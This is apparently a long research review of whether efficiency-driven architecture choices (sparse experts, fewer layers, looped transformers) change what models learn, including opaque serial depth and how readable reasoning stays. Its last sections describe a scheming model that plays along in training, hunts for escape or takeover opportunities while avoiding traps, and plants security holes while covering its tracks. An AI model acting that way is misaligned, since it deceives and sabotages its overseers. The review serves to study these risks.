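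Pruning experiments give indirect evidence about how much large models rely on their experts. *SPARE* (2026) gives a method for choosing how many experts to remove from each layer. With half the experts removed, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 82.8 on tests of science questions, programming and mathematics, compared with 83.4 for the full model. This fits the idea that reasoning depends less on total parameters than recall does. But the three tests didn't include a measure of factual recall like TriviaQA, and removing experts after training is different from training without them.

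DeepSeek's tests of V4-Flash and V4-Pro suggest the same, since longer reasoning helped the smaller model less with knowledge. None of these results replicates Nakamura's sweep at production scale, which would require training several large models with different numbers of experts on the same data, with a well-tuned learning rate for each.

### What selection for low loss changes

A developer who chooses an architecture by loss alone could keep adding experts after mathematical reasoning has started to decline. This is realistic, since Moonshot used validation loss to compare numbers of experts for K2, although developers also test their models on mathematics and code and could notice the decline. Selecting for low loss per FLOP can therefore shift a model from computing answers toward recalling stored ones. A speed prior that favors lookup tables over slow rules would push in the same direction.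 With enough data, though, extra experts can improve both recall and reasoning.

These experiments support the second link in the argument only for abilities. None of them measured what a model tries to achieve, and a model that recalls more facts could have the same goals as one that calculates better. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of the algorithm that produced them. A lower score could mean that a model has learned a different method, or that it uses the same method less reliably. Nakamura and colleagues found that models with different numbers of experts solved partly different GSM8K problems, but two training runs of the same design might also differ in this way.

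## Small networks in which architecture decides the rule learned

In small networks, researchers can sometimes work out the algorithm a network has learned from its weights and activations instead of guessing at it from test scores. They can then change the architecture, keep the training data the same, and see whether the algorithm changes. A standard task for this is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1.

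### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Each network represents every number as a vector, and after training these vectors often lie around a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this circular structure a robust regularity across studies of the task. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to compute the sum from the circle.

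Suppose there are only 12 numbers, spaced 30° apart around a circle, so that 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in an earlier study, adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

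The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at 15° and about a quarter of the way out from the center. The average of 0 and 1 is also at 15°, but close to the edge, and the average of 5 and 8 is at 195°, on the opposite side of the center. The averages of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on this line through the center, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the nearest line, which takes addition and absolute values but no multiplication of one input by another.

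This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 falls at the center, and so does the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to classify. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three circles together gave 91%.

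On each circle, the algorithms give a possible answer c these scores, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula lowers the network's confidence when a and b are far apart on the circle, so researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking for this pattern.

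Zhong and colleagues found that the form of attention determined whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Ordinary attention calculates weights from the tokens and multiplies the tokens' vectors by them, so the network can multiply inputs. The constant attention they tested gives every token the same fixed weight, so it only adds the vectors. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. They also measured how much a network's confidence depended on the distance between a and b, where values near 0 mean strong dependence. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

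Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions and varied the network's width from 32 to 512. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share. They suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, which still produces only one weight per token. Some networks near the boundary seemed to mix the two algorithms.

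A network with constant attention takes slightly less computation because it has no attention weights to calculate. On this account, an architecture that needs less computation led to an algorithm that avoids multiplication. But the comparison leaves out most of the networks that learned the task. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues didn't analyze in detail.

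### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 1 is the only number below 12 that fits both. But 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use this way. Instead, each neuron in the first layer responds to a range of answers that are neighbors on its circle, and the network finds the answer where the ranges from several circles overlap.

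In this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one general method. McCracken and colleagues tested it on transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers, and still found that architecture affects how a network applies the method. Simple networks with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for their inputs used about half as many circles as there were numbers, or 29 for modulo 59. Adding either another layer or trainable input vectors reduced this to a small number, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

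*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention. These values should form a ring if a network uses the Clock algorithm. In the models that Zhong's group had released, they formed the filled disc of the Pizza algorithm, even with ordinary attention. The team then compared hundreds of newly trained networks by recording which inputs activated each neuron most. The distance between the resulting distributions was 0.02 for networks with constant and ordinary attention, and about 0.1 between either kind and networks that simply add the two input vectors. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

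One architectural change did have a large effect. When a network received the two vectors side by side instead of added together, the values formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and confidence no longer depended on the distance between a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of solutions, because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. But one could reasonably count it as a difference in the network's internal computation.

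A search found no reply from Zhong's group. Their measurements of the final outputs do differ between the two kinds of attention, so the disagreement is over whether that difference amounts to a different algorithm. The two later papers share several authors, so they aren't independent, but the second is hard to dismiss because it used Zhong's own models. The claim that ordinary attention leads a network to the Clock is now doubtful. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that some architectural choices, such as how the inputs are combined, change how a network represents the problem.

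Even if the Clock and the Pizza are different, a network that has learned either one perfectly gives the same answer to each of the 3,481 possible sums. Architecture matters more for safety if it affects what a network does with inputs unlike those in its training data.

### Two grammatical rules that fit the same sentences

Studies of grammar provide such a case. To turn "The dogs do sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves the helping verb to the front and gets "Do the dogs sleep?" A learner who had seen only simple examples like this could explain them by either of two rules. The word-order rule moves the first helping verb in the sentence, and the structure rule moves the helping verb of the main clause. For "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", the structure rule correctly gives "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?", while the word-order rule gives "Don't the dogs that bark do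 sleep?"

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks only on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. The networks differed in how they updated this summary (SRN, GRU or LSTM). Some could also look back at earlier words through attention, which selected words either by location alone or by both location and content. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the helping verb the structure rule requires. Each figure is the median of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

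| Network | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

A low score nearly always meant the network had followed the word-order rule. The exception was the SRN with attention by location, which split almost evenly between the rules. No single feature of the architecture explains the pattern, because changing attention from location to content made SRNs more likely to follow the structure rule but GRUs much less likely.

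McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs to a limit that keeps the numbers in a GRU's summary between −1 and 1. This limit may make it harder for a GRU to count words, and one of an LSTM's two vectors doesn't have it. Adding the limit to LSTMs with location-based attention raised their score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the equivalent GRUs lowered theirs from 78% to 54%.

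The researchers also tested networks that combine words according to a grammatical tree supplied with each sentence. When both the part that read the sentence and the part that wrote the question used the tree, 99% of test questions began with the right verb. Giving the networks incorrect trees reduced this to 5%. Marking the correct tree with brackets in the text, without building it into the network, gave only 35%.

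The group used another task to test whether any of these networks had a general bias toward structure. The networks had to change past-tense verbs to the present, which meant making each verb singular or plural. The training data again fit two rules, matching the verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. Every ordinary recurrent network matched the verb to the nearest noun, with a median score of 4% or less for the correct main verb. The tree network scored 94%. The bias toward structure that some recurrent networks had shown on questions therefore did not extend to this task.

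When McCoy and colleagues included examples that clearly supported one rule, both tree networks and ordinary GRUs learned that rule, so the tree did not force a network to use the structure rule. The architecture worked more like a prior than a hard budget, since it affected which rule a network learned only when the data left the choice open. It also made a rule more likely without guaranteeing that every network would learn it. Individual SRNs with attention by content, for example, scored anywhere from 17% to 90%.

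### Depth, width and data

McCoy's networks were not transformers and were not pretrained on ordinary text. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which features of a transformer favor the structure rule after such pretraining. They took T5-family models pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text and fine-tuned each one on 100,000 ambiguous examples of forming questions or turning active sentences into passive ones. They then tested it on 10,000 examples where the rules give different answers.

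Parameter count alone didn't explain the results. One model with four layers in each of its two halves had more parameters than a narrower model with 12 in each, but did no better on questions and significantly worse on passives. Mueller and Linzen also fitted lines relating accuracy to a rescaled parameter count. The slope was 0.70 when they varied the number of layers, 0.25 when they varied the width of the feed-forward blocks, and 0.13 when they varied the length of the token vectors.

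They also trained smaller models from scratch on either 10 million words of Wikipedia or 5 million words of speech addressed to children. The table shows how often these models moved the right verb in new questions.

| Layers in each half | Wikipedia | Speech to children |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 49% |
| 4 | 35% | 58% |
| 8 | 46% | 73% |
| 16 | 48% | 70% |

Adding layers beyond eight brought little or no improvement. The training text mattered at least as much as depth, since a two-layer model trained on speech to children did about as well as a 16-layer model trained on twice as many words of Wikipedia. Deeper models in this comparison also had more parameters, although widening the eight-layer models didn't help consistently. On Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 7% in the smallest model to 46% in a medium-sized one, then fell to 26% in the largest.

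Later work shifts the explanation further towards training data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) extends the method to five ambiguous tasks for transformers trained from scratch. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) notes that earlier studies attributed the structure rule to either the architecture or the training objective, and emphasizes the training data instead. It also describes networks that start with the word-order rule and switch to the structure rule later in training. A test at one point in training may therefore not show which rule an architecture eventually favors.

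These results suggest that removing layers to save computation could make a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. Adding experts doesn't remove layers, and none of these experiments included sparse models, so the results don't show which rule a model with more experts would tend to learn.

### Why rules are only a partial analogy for goals

The grammar experiments are the closest controlled parallel to a central worry about AI goals. A model could behave exactly as its developers want in training because it has the goal they intended, or because it has a different goal that leads to the same behavior there. In the experiments, two rules produce the same outputs in training and different ones later. Researchers can change the architecture alone and measure how often networks learn each rule. McCoy's results show that even a detail with no obvious connection to grammar, such as a limit on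 the size of some numbers, can affect which rule a network learns. The experiments were about learning language, so applying them to goals is an inference.

A rule for moving a verb is much simpler than a goal. A network can follow the rule without planning, comparing outcomes or representing anything about its own training. An architecture that favors one grammatical rule might not affect which outcomes a more capable model pursues, or whether it pursues any.

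The analogy is even weaker for a model that deliberately conceals a wrong goal than for one that has learned a wrong goal by accident. McCoy and colleagues could settle which rule a network learned by adding sentences for which the rules gave different answers. A deceptive model could get the added examples right too, so they might not expose its goal. It would also need extra reasoning to work out when to behave well, whereas a network can follow either grammatical rule without hiding the other.

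The researchers also knew both rules in advance, so they could write sentences to tell them apart. Developers don't have a list of the goals a large model might have learned, and there are probably more than two possibilities.

### The internals of dense and sparse models

Since 2025, researchers have begun to directly compare the internals of dense and sparse networks. They have mostly studied superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by overlapping them. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network harder to interpret.

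Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained toy networks to compress a list of 100 artificial features and then reconstruct it. The dense network compressed the list to 20 dimensions. The sparse networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, so all the networks had the same total number of parameters apart from the router. Superposition was greatest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose.

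The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately, with an error about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Packing more features into the same space helped it do the task, so the sparse networks' cleaner representation made them less accurate. But the dense network used more computation, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with equal computation.

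Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They tested how well they could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is probably dedicated to the concept. One neuron was often nearly as good as many in sparse models, but usually much worse in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters.

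The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the effect, because OLMoE, a sparse model with 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, had cleaner neurons than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Herbst and colleagues suggest that the trend, encouraged by scaling laws, toward using fewer experts out of a larger total is also making models' neurons more specialized. This is unusually close to the claim that choosing an architecture for efficiency changes what happens inside the model.

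The evidence has two main weaknesses. Herbst and colleagues compared existing models, which may differ in training data and methods as well as architecture. Their test may also favor sparse models. For each concept, they tested every expert and kept the best result, and the best of many experts could score well partly by chance. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so those tokens were already partly sorted. A stronger test would train dense and sparse models on the same data and give both the same tokens to classify.

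Specialized neurons don't necessarily mean that a model relies more on stored answers. Herbst and colleagues found that experts often handle narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Such an expert resembles a small procedure, which the router calls when needed, more than a list of facts. Cleaner neurons also don't show which rule the model would follow when its training data fit more than one, because a dense and a sparse model could follow the same rule while storing the relevant concepts differently.

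These studies either set the architecture by hand or compared existing models. None selected an architecture for its efficiency and then checked which rule it had learned. Mueller and Linzen's study comes closest, because many of its models came from Tay and colleagues, who recommended deeper, narrower designs that performed similarly with fewer parameters. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better on the new questions, with a correlation of 0.67. Selecting these models for efficiency or low loss might therefore have favored the structure rule over the shortcut. Testing whether this holds for sparse models would require training dense and sparse networks on ambiguous data, keeping the design with the lowest loss at each compute budget, and testing it where the two rules give different answers.

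## Serial depth in sparse and dense models

In Mueller and Linzen's experiments, adding layers favored the structure rule more than adding width did. The number of layers also limits how many steps a network can perform in sequence before it outputs a token, whereas wider vectors or more experts only let it do more in parallel. If developers who choose sparse models also use fewer layers, their models can complete only shorter chains of reasoning internally.

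### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses opaque serial depth to measure how much a model can work out without writing any of it down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens.

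The depth calculation breaks the network into simple operations. Each one either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Operations that don't depend on each other run in parallel, so they count as one step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains.

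Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), for a total of 3.

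The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening each hidden layer from four neurons to eight would raise it to only 11, but adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13.

Strictly, the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of this circuit, because a large enough circuit could replace almost any computation with a shallow lookup in a table of every possible input and its answer. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, so they count the steps in a known circuit, which gives an upper bound on the depth.

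For a transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and vectors of length D, the bound grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D)

The log T comes from attention, which adds up information from all the earlier tokens, and the log D comes from multiplying vectors by matrices. Doubling the vector length adds only one step to each matrix multiplication, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the whole bound. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens written. Attention lets a token use earlier tokens' vectors only from lower layers, so no hidden chain can be longer than the stack of layers.

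Width can't always make up for missing depth. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including a general form of planning, are solvable in a reasonable number of steps but not by shallow circuits of reasonable size. If they are right, adding experts to a shallow network wouldn't let it solve large versions of these problems in one pass.

### The sparse model and Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bound from a network's code. It gave 4,096 for a sparse model with 11 billion active and 91 billion total parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense Google model. They concluded that sparse models probably have lower serial depth than dense ones.

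The two models differ in more than sparsity. The sparse one has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. The evaluation used 512 tokens of text for the sparse model and Gemma's maximum of about 128,000 for Gemma. Gemma's vectors are also longer, with 3,840 entries instead of 2,048.

We can use the researchers' separate hand count for Gemma to estimate how much each difference matters. The first row below is their result. The other rows apply their method while changing Gemma's design one step at a time to match the sparse model.

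| Design | Depth counted by hand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B at 128,000 tokens | 8,754 | – |
| At 512 tokens | 8,546 | 208 |
| With 28 layers instead of 48 | 5,006 | 3,540 |
| With narrower vectors, attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 4,724 | 282 |
| Without three normalization steps in each layer | 3,408 | 1,316 |

The number of layers accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction. The last row is less certain because the estimate assumes that the sparse model, described as "vanilla", does not rescale its vectors at the three extra points in each layer where Gemma does.

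The network in the last row is still dense. For Gemma models, the program's results are 27% to 29% higher than the hand counts, so the program would probably give this network a depth of about 4,350. That is close to the 4,096 it gave the sparse model, so routing probably has little effect on the sparse model's depth.

Gemma 3 1B supports this explanation. It is dense, with less than a tenth of the sparse model's active parameters and two fewer layers, but the program gave it a depth of 5,728. Something other than their size must make Gemma's layers deeper.

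There is also no obvious reason why routing would shorten the chain. Suppose a layer runs eight experts, each 8,192 wide. Adding up the results inside each expert takes 13 steps and combining the eight experts takes another 3, for a total of 16. A dense block with the same total width, 65,536, also takes 16 steps. Computing the router's scores adds a few more steps to the sparse layer.

A later result from the same program suggests the opposite. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, found in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* a depth of 21,235 for the sparse Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. But the program overstates the sparse model's depth. The model's code sorts the tokens so that each expert can process its share together, then restores their original order. The program counts this sorting as serial computation, although it only makes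 the model run faster.

So neither comparison measures the effect of sparsity. A fair test would keep the number of layers, the normalization and the length of text the same, and change only the feed-forward blocks. The theoretical bound suggests that the difference would be small.

### How active parameters relate to layers

Sparsity could still reduce depth indirectly, by letting developers reach the same loss with a smaller active network. How many layers they would save depends on the ratio of width to depth they choose.

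In a standard transformer layer with vectors of length d, attention has about 4d² parameters. Krajewski and colleagues note that the feed-forward block usually expands each vector to four times its length, which adds another 8d². A network with L layers therefore has about 12d²L active parameters. In their search for compute-optimal designs, they assumed that d is 64 times the number of layers. Putting d = 64L into the formula gives

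active parameters = 12 × (64L)² × L = 49,152 × L³

The number of layers therefore grows as the cube root of the active parameters. In Clark's example, a sparse model with 5 million active parameters matched a dense one with 55 million, 11 times as many. The cube root of 11 is 2.2, so the sparse model would have about 5 layers instead of 10. Under Clark's law, a sparse model with 1 billion active parameters would match a dense one with only 3.8 times as many, so it would have about 27 layers instead of 43, a reduction by a factor of 1.6.

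This is an inference from the two sets of results, and no one has measured it. It also assumes that developers use the efficiency of sparse models to shrink the active network. If they instead keep the active network the same size and get a lower loss, they have no reason to remove layers.

Data on existing models suggest that serial depth grows even more slowly than the cube root of active parameters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimated the depth of a range of open models and found that it closely followed the number of layers and grew roughly as active parameters to the power of 0.26. By that trend, an 11-fold cut in active parameters reduces depth by a factor of 1.9, and a 3.8-fold cut reduces it by a factor of 1.4. The Gemma 3 family fits this trend better than the cube root. The number of layers rises from 26 in the 1-billion-parameter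 model to 62 in the 27-billion-parameter model, a factor of 2.4, whereas the cube root predicts a factor of 3.

Their figures aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's, because they count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step. This lets them combine several operations, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is only 1,954, compared with 4,490 in DeepMind's count by hand. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

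L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where S is the length of the text and the logarithms are rounded up. The formula has no term for the number of experts, so storing more parameters doesn't change the depth unless it also changes the layers or the vectors. Kimi K2 seems to fit this. It stores about a trillion parameters, but its 61 layers are no more than the 62 of Gemma 3 27B, a dense model with a similar number of active ones.

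Two sparse models in the Redwood data have much more depth per layer than the others:

- DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalization procedure many times in each layer, which adds about 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. Each run of the procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues regard this extra depth as a flaw in their measure.
- Kimi K3 can calculate the running summary in its attention layers for many tokens in parallel, but doing so takes more steps than ordinary attention. Sheffield and colleagues think this could make K3 somewhat harder to monitor, though less so than getting the same depth from extra layers.

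Moonshot adopted K3's form of attention for efficiency, but it increased the model's hidden serial depth. Selecting for less computation can therefore either increase or reduce serial depth.

Depth also increases as models grow, which counteracts any reduction from sparsity. Sheffield and colleagues assume that training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and that active parameters grow as its square root. Depth would then grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. At that rate, two years of growth would cancel the 1.4- to 1.6-fold reduction estimated above for a model with 1 billion active parameters.

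It is also unclear how much such a reduction would limit a model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a comment by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who says he has asked experts in circuit complexity about this. So far, they have told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. A model with 27 layers instead of 43 might fail at some tasks, but nobody has shown that losing those layers rules out any particular kind of reasoning.

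### Written reasoning

A model can do a longer calculation by writing down intermediate results. After each token, it starts again at its first layer with the new token added to its input. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the calculation can be about 1,000 times as deep as a single pass, while the opaque serial depth stays almost the same.

A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per active parameter, so models with fewer active parameters use less computation per token. The dense model has 3.8 billion parameters and 43 layers, and the sparse model has 1 billion active parameters and 27 layers. To run a calculation through about 430 layers in sequence, the dense model needs 10 tokens and 76 billion FLOPs, while the sparse model needs 16 tokens but only 32 billion FLOPs, less than half as many. These figures leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

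Under the cube-root rule, shrinking a model reduces the computation per layer faster than the number of layers. A developer who switches to a smaller sparse model may therefore get more serial reasoning from the same serving budget, provided the model does more of its reasoning in writing. More of each long chain of reasoning would then be in text that people can read.

Text also carries much less information than the network's internal vectors. The vocabulary of DeepMind's sparse model has 151,936 tokens, so each written token can convey at most about 17 bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits. Some calculations may need to pass on more than a few words at a time, and writing can't fully replace extra layers for those.

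People can read each token, but the text may not accurately describe the reasoning behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as interpretable requires judgment, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make written reasoning harder to understand. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as interpretable even if ordinary training has garbled the text. They do this so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it, but as a result, a low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

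### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

In continuous latent reasoning, the network feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't interpret these vectors, the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. For DeepMind's sparse model, 1,000 such steps would raise the depth from about 4,000 to about 4 million without changing the computation in each pass.

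Looped transformers, which Chen and colleagues tested at small scale, increase depth less. Running 30 layers twice gives the depth of 60 ordinary layers but needs only half the storage. Raschka points out that the repeated passes add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do. They may also let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but making the model larger may do the same.

Sources disagree on whether looping saves computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. According to an AI-written research summary in the forum post on Astra, however, adding parameters has usually worked better than adding loops for the same amount of computation. The largest looped model in that summary, Loopie, runs its layers only twice. Loopie is also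 sparse, with about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters active, so developers can combine looping with sparsity.

If the less favorable summary is right, a developer who counts only FLOPs would choose more experts and few loops. A developer who must also limit memory would have more reason to loop, because looping adds computation without adding parameters. Penalizing storage as well as computation could therefore lead to greater hidden depth than penalizing computation alone.

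DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on the sparse Gemma 4 26B A4B, shows how much serial depth depends on what people can interpret. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, each time passing on the revised tokens and a set of vectors. If people can't interpret the vectors, the program calculates a depth of 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the original model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make the depth about a third as large.

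When Engels and colleagues then limited the vectors to information about the eight most likely tokens at each position, the model did just as well on their tests. If people can interpret those tokens, the depth is only 1.1 times that of the original model. Many of the tokens were guesses at the final text, but others were hard to explain. The researchers warn that future models could have less readable vectors. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth, because pretraining didn't give its vectors a clear human meaning.

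### OpenAI's statement about Astra

The only public figure for the depth of a recent closed model is relative to GPT-4. In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The forum post quotes his reply at length, Sheffield and colleagues quote the sentence about depth, and Kahn quotes other parts.

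Pachocki's statement makes a very deep loop unlikely in the version of Astra he was describing. It doesn't give an absolute depth, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture and he doesn't say in the quoted passage whether he was counting layers or individual operations.

A factor of two could still be a large change. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At their estimated rate of growth, ordinary scaling would take more than three years to double the depth. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Redwood paper, also pointed out that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and might be able to raise it later with little or no further training.

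Sheffield and colleagues add that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They think greater depth could be part of the reason, but the public evidence doesn't establish the cause. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons he says don't depend on architectural changes.

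## Whether pressure on computation would select against deceptive goals

A deceptive model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. It has to do some reasoning that an honest model can skip, and that reasoning takes computation. If developers prefer architectures that need little computation, they might make deceptive models less likely without intending to. The case for this is so far almost entirely theoretical.

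### The extra reasoning that deception takes

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger imagines a model whose only goal is to collect gold coins. To do well in training, it first has to work out that pleasing its developers now will let it collect more coins later. A model that already shares its developers' goals can skip this reasoning. Hubinger considers speed the only respect in which deceptive models do worse than honest ones.

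The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, divides the extra reasoning into three parts:

- **Deciding to play along.** The model reasons from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training.
- **Checking for opportunities.** It works out whether it could now escape or take over, without falling for fake opportunities that people have set up as traps.
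- **Early undermining.** It acts against its developers while they still control it, for example by putting security holes in code, and covers its tracks. A deceptive model can leave this part out.

Carlsmith thinks deciding is probably easy for a capable model. Checking could take much more work if developers monitor the model closely and keep trying to trick it, and early undermining would take even more. He compares this to lying about a murder, where the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent, while an innocent person only has to remember where they were that night.

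A deceptive model's goal may also be simpler to specify than an honest model's. Hubinger argues that an honest model's weights have to specify the goal its developers intended, which could take a long description. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want. Carlsmith expects the difference in description length to be small, because a capable model already represents ideas such as "what humans would approve of" and its goal only has to refer to them.

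Three simplified designs show the tradeoff:

| Design | What it stores about goals | What it does each time it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The intended goal | Pursues the intended goal |
| Deceptive, works out the intended goal | A simple goal of its own | Decides to play along, works out the intended goal, then pursues it |
| Deceptive, stores the intended goal | Both goals and a test for when to switch | Runs the test, then pursues the intended goal |

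The deceptive design that stores both goals is longer and slower than the honest one, so a prior that penalizes length and time disfavors it. The deceptive design that works out the intended goal is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which of these two gets more weight depends on how much running time carries the same penalty as one bit of length.

### How much a small delay counts

The speed priors of Schmidhuber and of Filan and colleagues barely penalize small delays. Under the weight 2⁻ˡ/t, a program that takes 0.1% longer loses about 0.1% of its weight. A deceptive program that is one bit shorter than the honest one gets more weight unless it takes more than twice as long, or more than four times as long under Schmidhuber's version. If deception shortens the description, neither prior gives much protection against it.

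Carlsmith compares the computation and parameters involved as shares of a network's total. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. He assumes that storing or pointing to a concept like honesty takes at most a million of a trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. He argues that it would be strange for the smaller saving in parameters to outweigh the larger saving in computation.

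These methods give opposite answers. Saving a million parameters saves at least a million bits, which under 2⁻ˡ/t would outweigh any realistic difference in running time. Nobody knows which method is closer to gradient descent's actual bias. Theorists define speed priors for Turing machines and circuits, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that it isn't clear how far they apply to neural networks, if at all.

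Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy. A network might do the deceptive reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. His best guess is that deception's disadvantage in speed outweighs its advantage in simplicity, but he adds that other factors, such as when developers stop training, could easily matter more than either.

### Stored conclusions, lookup tables and inner search

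Memory weakens the argument from speed. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, also by Hubinger, points out that a deceptive model can look up what the developers want if it has a way to store its idea of that. Carlsmith thinks the decision to play along would be easier to store than the check for opportunities to defect, which the model might have to repeat. But once the stored rule "do well in training" produces good behavior, gradient descent might keep the rule and remove the deceptive goal that led to it.

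A much stronger penalty on time creates a different problem, because the fastest program is often a lookup table that fails on new inputs. Hubinger's example is a program that predicts how balls bounce in a box. If balls in the training data collide only with their neighbors, a speed prior favors a program that checks only for those collisions, and its predictions fail once the balls mix. More varied training data would help. Without it, the penalty produces a model that isn't deceptive but performs poorly.

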